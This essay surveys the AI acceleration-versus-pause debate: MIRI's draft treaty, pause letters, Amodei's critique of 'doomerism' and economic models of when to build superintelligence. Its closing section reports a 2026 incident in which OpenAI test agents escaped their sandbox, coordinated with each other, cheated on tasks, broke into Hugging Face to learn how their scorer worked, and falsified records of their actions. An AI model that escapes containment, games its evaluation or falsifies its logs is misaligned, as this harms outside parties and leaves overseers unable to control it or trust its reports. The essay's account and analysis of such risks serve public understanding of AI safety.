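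Joy's model for giving up a technology was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He admitted that commercial technologies would be harder to police. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, which would require companies to give up some secrets and individuals some privacy. The convention is a mixed precedent, because the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

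### The modern argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known modern case in a book whose title is also its conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, say that superintelligence would kill everyone if people built it with anything like today's methods. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI, share many of the premises but are much less certain of the outcome. The common argument runs roughly as follows:

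1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed soon.
2. Nobody knows how to give such a system reliable goals.
3. AI capabilities are growing faster than the knowledge needed to solve that problem.
4. If a superintelligence acted against humanity, people would probably not get a second chance.
5. Therefore nobody should build one until researchers have solved the problem.

The premise about goals comes from how companies make AI. An automated process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well in training. Programmers don't write its behaviour line by line. In a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), four MIRI researchers explain that nobody can set the weights by hand to give a model a chosen goal, or be sure how it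 will act in situations unlike its training. They add that developers have failed at easier problems. Users can still trick frontier models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that language models only predict the next item in a sequence. On this view, programmers use traditional methods that people can understand to build the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans. This describes some early agents better than current ones. Developers now train the models themselves to carry out long tasks, so much of the planning happens inside the weights.

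In a 2024 article in *Science* on the gap between AI capability and safety, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. They called for more safety research and stronger government oversight, so people can accept that the gap exists without wanting a complete halt. Some AI companies hope to close the gap by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. This argument is not conclusive, because people can sometimes check an answer they could not have found, and so might get useful work from an AI they only partly trust. But they would need to know which of its answers they could really check.

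Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with superintelligence to a chess match against a modern program, which beats even the best human players. A spectator can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison has limits, because chess has fixed rules and a program can practise it millions of times, while nobody can practise taking over the world. Amodei is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky but also takes the danger seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines 50 million AI systems in a data centre, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks they would have a "fairly good shot" at taking over the world if they chose to, and he disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about how likely they are to choose it.

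### Can anyone test it?

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) says the book treats loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. A review in Lawfare replied that the book doesn't prove this, because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Collier's *More Was Possible* also criticizes the book for not fully explaining some of its premises.

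Events beforehand matter most for testing the theory. If weaker systems cause small disasters first, people can learn from them. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only once AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They may be right, but if so, good behaviour by weaker systems can never count for much against the theory. Scher and colleagues do partly answer Andreessen's demand for something that would prove decelerationists wrong. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and broadly agree that their methods work.

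The case for caution also doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, and Scher and colleagues think 10% is more than enough to justify a halt, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. That is a serious reply to Andreessen's charge that delay is a form of murder, if delay would make the catastrophe less likely.

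### From a six-month pause to a treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter to all AI labs. The signatories asked the labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading lab announced such a pause and no government imposed one. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, within months. According to Scher and colleagues, he has since indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him.

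Some people who shared the signatories' fears also disliked the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a blog post about Amodei's essay, that he called the letter a mistake at the time. One weakness was the six-month limit. The signatories hoped that labs would use the pause to agree on safety rules, but there was no reason to expect anyone to solve alignment that quickly.

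In October 2025, the same institute organised a statement that replaced the time limit with conditions. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Tens of thousands of people signed within weeks, including Hinton, who had not signed the 2023 letter. No government has enacted the ban. It would leave most uses of AI alone, which makes it easier to support. But nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so a government that wanted to prevent one would have to restrict something earlier in development.

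PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general models. An international agency would allow further training only when developers can show that it is safe. The movement's members have protested in several countries, but no government has adopted their programme.

The most demanding proposal is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues put forward in November 2025. It would limit AI training to below the scale companies had already reached, restrict research as well as computing, and let countries use force against violators.

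### What the draft agreement would do

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs.

| Total training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring, using methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
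| Further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting training computation instead. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times their upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

Countries would have 120 days to register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a small group could hide a modest project but would find it hard to train a frontier model in secret.

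Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² a little over four years from now, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a week. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, but not research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis.

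Verification would begin in chip factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them. This makes it feasible to track new chips from the start. In data centres, inspectors would use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work to check that operators had described it honestly. They would also interview researchers, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

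If someone produced credible evidence of a secret project, the suspected country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But these surprise inspections would need the consent of every member of an executive council, initially just the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious gap in a treaty meant for two governments that don't trust each other, although a refusal would look suspicious and both countries' intelligence services would keep watching.

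Countries would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of countries that had never signed.

### Why not wait and pause later?

Scher and colleagues expect many readers to prefer a pause later, when the danger is clearer. They answer that nobody can reliably say when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for the threshold may find that developers have already crossed it. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to control how people run it as well as prevent further training, which is more intrusive than preventing training alone. During the delay, chips would also keep spreading, and governments might build secret data centres.

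The argument from unpredictability is too broad on its own. The signatories of the 2023 letter could have made it about GPT-4, and companies have since trained far more capable models without a catastrophe on the scale they feared. The argument about running dangerous models is stronger, and the draft may already be out of date. In August 2025 it said that existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. By January 2026 Amodei reported that AI wrote much of Anthropic's code and was substantially speeding up work on the next generation. If he is right, a treaty that mainly limits training is no longer enough. That would support the draft's warning about delay, but governments would also need a more intrusive agreement than the one it proposes.

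They want the halt to last as long as necessary, possibly decades. They concede that a shorter pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might not be long enough. A long halt also risks a compute overhang, in which unused computing power builds up and allows a sudden jump afterwards. The draft would let the council limit chip production partly for this reason.

### Would enforcement be oppressive?

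Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to centralise AI hardware and track researchers, a real problem that Andreessen caricatures with his image of thugs in helicopters seizing computer chips. They argue that having no agreement would be worse, because between one and ten people at a private company might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. They also note that the United States already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

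The nuclear comparison works well for data centres, which are large, expensive and few, but less well for ideas. The draft would forbid people to publish or teach prohibited research as well as to do it, and a footnote suggests that countries might treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. If algorithms kept improving despite the research ban, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor them or let the agreement fail. Scher and colleagues say that such monitoring would be morally undesirable and might be impossible.

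Their claim that the alternative is worse also depends on superintelligence being fairly close. If it were many decades away, people would have to put up with the surveillance long before it protected them.

### Would one country's pause achieve anything?

Sacks's warning that China would race ahead if America paused is a good objection to a unilateral pause, which Scher and colleagues don't propose. They largely agree with him, estimating that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries agreed to pause without enforcement elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that every country must join, or at least that the coalition must be able to stop those that don't.

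It is harder to say whether the two rivals would sign, since Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough to do so in mid-2025. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Joy's example of biological weapons is somewhat encouraging, since the United States gave them up first and a treaty followed. But a country with nuclear weapons had little need of biological ones, whereas governments expect AI to bring them wealth and military strength.

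### The charge of "doomerism"

Amodei's essay, published on 26 January 2026, contains the best-known criticism of decelerationists by someone who shares many of their fears. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices" had dominated the debate, using language that recalled religion or science fiction. They had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them", and he thought this made a political backlash inevitable. He wanted limited rules first, with stronger ones if evidence emerged of a concrete, imminent danger. Another article in Lawfare praised this approach as a safeguard against premature action.

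Amodei also attacked the theory behind the most pessimistic forecasts. Its supporters argue that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI trained on many tasks will learn to seek power and eventually take it from humans. He called this a vague conceptual argument that people mistake for proof. He thinks it assumes an AI that pursues one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up many humanlike personalities from their training text. Developers then strengthen some of these, and can also teach a model how to go about its work.

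Mowshowitz answered that this misrepresents the people Amodei was criticising. He quoted Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals makes no difference, because an AI that wants paperclips and staples has as much use for power as one that wants only paperclips. Yudkowsky is right about that, but Amodei's stronger point is that training may also shape the means an AI is willing to use. A person with ambitious goals can still refuse to steal. Mowshowitz expects such quirks to disappear as AI becomes more capable, as he says happens when people master a narrow field. He supports this forecast with an analogy rather than evidence from AI systems.

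Amodei's critics have a stronger argument about the burden of proof. Mowshowitz also quoted Harlan Stewart, who accused the AI industry of asking for definitive proof that its work will destroy the world when it should have to show that the work is safe. People usually expect a drug company to test a new medicine before selling it, and they don't ask patients to prove that it is poisonous. Amodei rejects the theory that disaster is inevitable but still thinks AI could become an existential danger by less predictable routes. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction or take a moral idea to a murderous extreme. According to Scher and colleagues, he has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25%. Someone who believes that can't dismiss strong measures merely because disaster is unproven. Amodei can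 still argue that a particular measure would fail or do more harm than good, and he does so in some of his warnings about clumsy regulation.

The two sides therefore disagree most about whether clear evidence of danger would come in time to act on it. Whether Amodei's approach works depends on whether dangerous AI gives clear warning before it causes a catastrophe. In September 2026, he changed his position on slowing down.

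They also disagree about tactics. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a split between people who think moderate language preserves access to government and industry, and MIRI, which thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and might respond to plain speech. Amodei blames alarmists for the backlash against AI safety. Mowshowitz mainly blames a coordinated campaign by people with power and money at stake, though he admits that some advocates overreached. Neither gives enough evidence to settle who caused the backlash, and even if badly worded warnings contributed to it, they could still be true.

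### Reasons to slow down without extinction

Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched could still want AI to develop more slowly. Scher and colleagues say a halt would also help with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, and they invite support from people who aren't worried about misaligned AI.

The argument about jobs depends on the speed of automation. Andreessen may be right that new industries will eventually employ the people whom machines replace, but "eventually" could be too late for someone who loses a job at 50. If companies automate an occupation over 20 years, many of its workers can retire or retrain, and governments have time to change schools and taxes. Few workers can do either if it happens in two years. This is a good reason for gradual change or generous support for displaced workers, but a much weaker reason to stop frontier research for decades.

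Both sides can argue that their approach guards against concentration of power. A slower pace would let legislatures set rules before a few executives controlled a decisive technology. But the draft agreement would give Washington and Beijing a veto over the world's larger training runs, and Zuckerberg's complaint about control by a small elite would apply to that veto too.

Joy also worried that people might give up control without anyone taking it from them. He quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose terrorism he condemned but whose reasoning he thought had some merit. In the passage, people hand over one decision after another because machines decide better, until society is so dependent on them that switching them off would be suicide. No machine has to be hostile for this to happen, and no single step looks like a mistake, so a rule that requires clear evidence of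 danger might never apply.

Finally, decelerationists argue that a few companies have no right to transform everyone's lives without asking. Accelerationists can reply that nobody voted on electricity or the internet either, and that people show their approval by using AI. But customers can accept a risk only for themselves, and superintelligence could affect people who never used it. Relying on public consent is also risky for decelerationists, because voters might choose to go fast. The October 2025 statement requires scientific consensus as well as public support, so a popular vote alone would not be enough to lift the ban it proposes.

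## Formal models of how fast to go

Andreessen argues that people will die if AI arrives late, while Scher and colleagues warn that people may die if it arrives before anyone can control it. Economists and philosophers have tried to account for both in one calculation, weighing faster growth and longer lives against the risk of catastrophe.

They usually describe the danger with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate stays constant, then

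probability of survival = e^(−hazard × years).

If the hazard is 1% a year for 40 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, and humanity's chance of surviving is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. The chance of catastrophe is 33% rather than 40% because each year's hazard applies only if humanity has survived the years before it. Duration matters as much as the annual rate, so a hazard of 4% a year for ten years is equally dangerous.

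### How much risk is wealth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used this formula to ask when society should stop using a dangerous AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but brings a 1% risk of human extinction for each year of use. Society chooses how many years to run it. If people survive, they keep their new standard of living forever. (An economics journal published the final article, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024.)

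Another year of AI adds 10% to everyone's consumption and carries a 1% risk of losing everything. The trade is therefore worth making as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. In symbols, society should continue while

v(c) < g / δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the hazard rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. Since 6 is less than 10, society should switch the AI on. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

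How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Then v rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before, so welfare approaches a ceiling. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

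The answer is just as sensitive to the hazard rate. At 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on at any of these values of γ. Jones calls both hazard rates "completely made up".

The ceiling on welfare also weakens Andreessen's case for material abundance. When γ is 2, life today scores 6 on Jones's scale and life with infinite consumption scores only 7, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven risk of extinction to gain infinite consumption. Jones's own limit is half that, about 7%, because ordinary growth would make people much richer anyway.

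When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives change the result much more than greater wealth does. Jones shows this with a second model, in which society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
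| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and Jones points out that they are "in the same units" as the years that extinction would take away. So unless γ is close to 1, the best argument for moving fast is the prospect of better medicine. But the death rate in his model halves immediately, whereas real treatments need years of testing and manufacturing, so these limits are probably too generous.

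Jones also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma'*. A coding error affected the original results, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is sometimes the best choice.

### People alive now and people who might live later

Jones discounts the future, so distant generations count for less. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what follows if they count as much as present ones. His argument about "astronomical waste" begins like a case for acceleration. Stars are burning with nobody to use their energy, and if people could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

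But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead counts only the interests of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive today will eventually die. This is consistent with his view in 2003, when he noted that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance speed against safety.

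His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

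The 97% figure depends on treating 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Someone who thought the longer life was only twice as good would accept a risk of at most 50%. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. His later models value each additional year less than the one before.

He also asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. The forum version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives these waiting times. Each cell shows the wait first with all future years weighted equally, then with future years discounted by 3% a year.

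| Annual reduction in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now / launch now | Launch now / never | Launch now / never |
| 1% | Launch now / launch now | Launch now / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |

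People who disagree about the value of the distant future can still choose the same launch date if safety research is fast, but if it is slow, one might choose to launch immediately and another never to launch.

An earlier model helps explain the waiting times. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching AI against that of waiting. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as the background hazard would lower it. For people now alive, the background hazard is their death rate, about 2.5% a year. For humanity as a whole, it is only the risk of extinction from causes other than AI.

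This difference has a large effect. If AI starts with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's answer for existing people is to wait eight months. If only humanity's survival matters, and other dangers carry an illustrative extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait under the same assumptions about AI is about 29 years.

People alive today also have conflicting interests. Bostrom writes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Giving priority to the worst off therefore tends to favour speed. But a grandmother may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, and Bostrom doesn't claim that people's stated wishes match their narrow self-interest. For example, *Full speed ahead*, a blog post by a 58-year-old, calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in the present circumstances, even though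 its author has more reason to hurry than a younger person, by Bostrom's calculation.

Another critic, in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of ethics and wouldn't endorse its answer all things considered. That is a fair defence of the paper, but anyone who cites the 97% figure in favour of acceleration should mention his caveat.

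### Does the distant future justify delay?

A supporter of acceleration on the Effective Altruism Forum rejects using the 2003 argument against AI. The writer says that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and that people would laugh at such reasoning about housing or war. The writer also argues that an asteroid might leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed humanity could build a civilisation and settle the galaxy. The writer calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be terrible for the eight billion people alive now but would not leave the universe empty, so the writer thinks it should be weighed against the billions of lives that AI might save or improve.

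The point about prediction is weaker for extinction than for housing policy. The effects of extinction are unusually easy to predict because nobody can reverse it, whereas later governments can reverse a bad housing law. The point about replacement depends on whether the machines would have lives worth living, which is as uncertain here as in Verdon's argument about conscious successors.

The writer's comparison of present lives is more useful. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lose as many existing lives as raising extinction risk by 0.8 percentage points. The writer would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both choices follow from this arithmetic. The writer supports acceleration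 partly because they believe delay would hardly reduce the risk, since aircraft, cars and anaesthesia became safer through use.

Delay looks even worse if AI would save only people who are alive now. Delay looks better if the same treatments would arrive anyway, or if AI would at first prevent only a few of the deaths.

Caring about future generations doesn't always favour caution, either. Jones found that with very little discounting, an AI that made consumption infinite would justify a risk of only 3% when γ is 2. If it also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy longer lives. But Jones assumes that society must adopt AI now or never. If it could spend a century making AI safer and then get the same longer lives, nearly all of those generations would still benefit. This is why the 2003 argument favours delay and Jones's calculation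 doesn't.

### Standing still is risky too

In Jones's first model, the danger disappears when people switch the AI off. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a world in which dangerous technologies already exist, so stopping progress doesn't make it safe. At a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. To survive indefinitely, humanity has to bring the annual risk down towards zero.

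Growth can reduce the risk of catastrophe by bringing protective technologies sooner, which shortens the dangerous period. If the risk is 1% a year and the period lasts 100 years, the total chance of catastrophe is 63%. If progress is twice as fast and the period lasts 50 years, the chance is 39%. Growth also makes societies richer and more willing to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect this to produce an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which danger first rises with wealth and then falls.

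This reasoning works for state risk, the danger of living with a technology for another year. Inventing a technology can also be dangerous in itself, which is called transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain how speed affects transition risk in the newest version of their paper, quoted in the blog post *Strategy* (2026). Doubling the pace of experiments halves the time they take. If it also doubles the risk per year, the total risk stays the same, but if it quadruples the risk per year, the total doubles. In the second case, there is a limit to how fast a society should go, but the safest speed is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

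In that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and could easily be high. This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one for faster AI, because the 2024 paper mainly concerns accelerating all technology at once. A company that accelerates only its frontier models may create new dangers without bringing vaccines or alignment methods any sooner. Someone can also agree that the best speed is above zero and still think the current one is too high.

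### When would a pause help?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in detail. The model covers a period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months, whether or not the lab is training stronger models.

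To isolate the effect of timing, Gan first assumes that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start then adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard, because the lab spends another year with its early model. But its computing power quadruples during that year, so it later spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels of capability, which reduces the hazard by 0.201. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 4.7 percentage points.

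A later pause is worse because the lab keeps running a more dangerous model. A pause that starts around month 12.8 does not change the total risk, and one that starts later increases it.

These figures don't apply if safety research works. In a separate calculation where safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, pauses remain useful until roughly months 15 to 17, depending on how much computing power goes to safety. If the lab pauses at the start and moves all its computing power for capability research to safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

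Bostrom prefers a later pause. He recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then waiting, usually for months or a few years, before deploying it. He expects safety research to advance fastest when researchers can study the actual system. Gan finds that later pauses can become better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early discoveries stop being useful. In one such case, the best date to start the pause moves to month 9.2. But waiting with a finished AGI is a good plan only if people can contain it, and OpenAI's agents have already escaped during testing.

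### Compute overhang

Bostrom shares Scher and colleagues' concern that a pause could end in a compute overhang, with capabilities jumping once labs can use all the chips made during the pause. Algorithms might also have improved, and people would have had no chance to get used to the intermediate systems.

The 0.201 that Gan's early pause saves comes from this rapid catch-up, which helps in the model because it shortens the time people spend with each dangerous system. Gan assumes that the danger of making a given advance doesn't depend on how quickly the lab makes it. If rushing makes the advance itself more dangerous, for example because researchers have less time to notice problems, the overhang could increase the total risk. So the usual objection to a pause may be right, but the catch-up could also reduce the risk.

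A lab could also avoid the jump. After a year of growth, it needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to follow its original research schedule, and can put the rest into safety research or customer services. A pause would then need to specify how labs restart as well as require them to stop.

### What if a rival keeps going?

Most of these models assume a single decision-maker, although many actors influence how fast AI develops. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that the danger also depends on competition, resources and the institutions that shape how companies choose between speed and safety. No company may be able to adopt the best pace for humanity alone without losing ground to competitors.

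*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the problem to two countries, one six months ahead of the other. If the leader pauses alone, the follower overtakes it after about 12 months, not six, because the follower at first makes 81% of its progress by learning from the leader's discoveries and has fewer left to learn from as it catches up. Sacks is therefore right that a long unilateral pause would lose the lead, but in this scenario a short one would not.

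| What the countries do | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |

The last two figures are surprisingly similar, but this depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger for both. If each country's project instead stays dangerous until it is complete, even a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 7% under the original assumption. The model does not establish which assumption is right.

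A joint pause also becomes harder to maintain as computing power grows. After a year of growth, a country that secretly resumed work would need only 8.6 months to catch up with the leader's halted model, and after two years only 5.7, leaving the other country less time to discover the violation and respond. In Gan's example, both countries would choose to keep the agreement until about month 19, or month 32 if monitoring cost half as much. A pause lasting decades would therefore need the limits on chip production that Scher and colleagues' draft allows.

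### The numbers nobody has

The most obvious missing number is the hazard rate. Nobody can estimate it from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because we have no record of civilisations that built superintelligence. Gan's 75% is a judgment, and AI researchers in surveys typically give 5 to 10%. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a 12-month pause reduces a 5% risk to 1.9% and a 90% risk to 57%. People who start from such different figures will disagree about whether the same pause is worthwhile.

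The productivity of safety research is even harder to estimate. In Gan's model, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, but that figure comes from assuming that a year-long pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, so it can't serve as evidence that pauses work. Under other assumptions about the pause, the highest productivity figure is nearly double the lowest. Researchers can count how often a model deceives its users before and after a new training method, but they don't know how much a drop in deception lowers the chance of losing control.

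Nobody can measure how speed affects danger either, because that would require observing several transitions to superintelligence at different speeds, and there may be only one.

Economists have some evidence about γ and the value of life from people who accept dangerous jobs for higher pay. But those choices involve small risks and ordinary incomes, so economists can infer little from them about a 55-fold rise in consumption or a life of 1,400 years. No measurement can determine how much future people should count.

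One important input, whether early safety results still hold for stronger models, is easier to study. With each new generation of AI, researchers can check whether methods that worked on the last one still work. Early safety research is most valuable if they do, and in Gan's scenarios a pause achieves much less when half of that knowledge becomes useless along the way.

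## What AI systems have done so far

Formal models of AI development depend on hazard rates that nobody can measure, but people can observe how existing AI systems behave. By December 2026, these systems had done enough good and harm to test some of the two camps' expectations.

| Expectation | Who held it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no goals and will no more turn on people than a toaster will | Andreessen | OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack |
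| AI will carry out tasks in ways nobody wanted | Wiener, Scher and colleagues | Investigators have documented cases at all the major developers |
| Labs that neglect alignment will fall behind | Zuckerberg | Unclear, since models that often cheat are still on the market |
| AI will speed up AI research | Both camps | Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI |
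| AI will solve problems that people could not | Accelerationists | True in mathematics, unproven in medicine |
| AI will make everyone much richer | Andreessen | No clear sign yet |
| Superintelligence will kill everyone | Yudkowsky and Soares | Untested |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they escaped and compromised some of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

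The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. The report draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning and actions. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

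The test's designers had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, so the agents looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers. But they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

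In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The known damage was modest. The agents compromised systems at two companies and exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet. But the wider episode lasted two months before anyone realised what was happening, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

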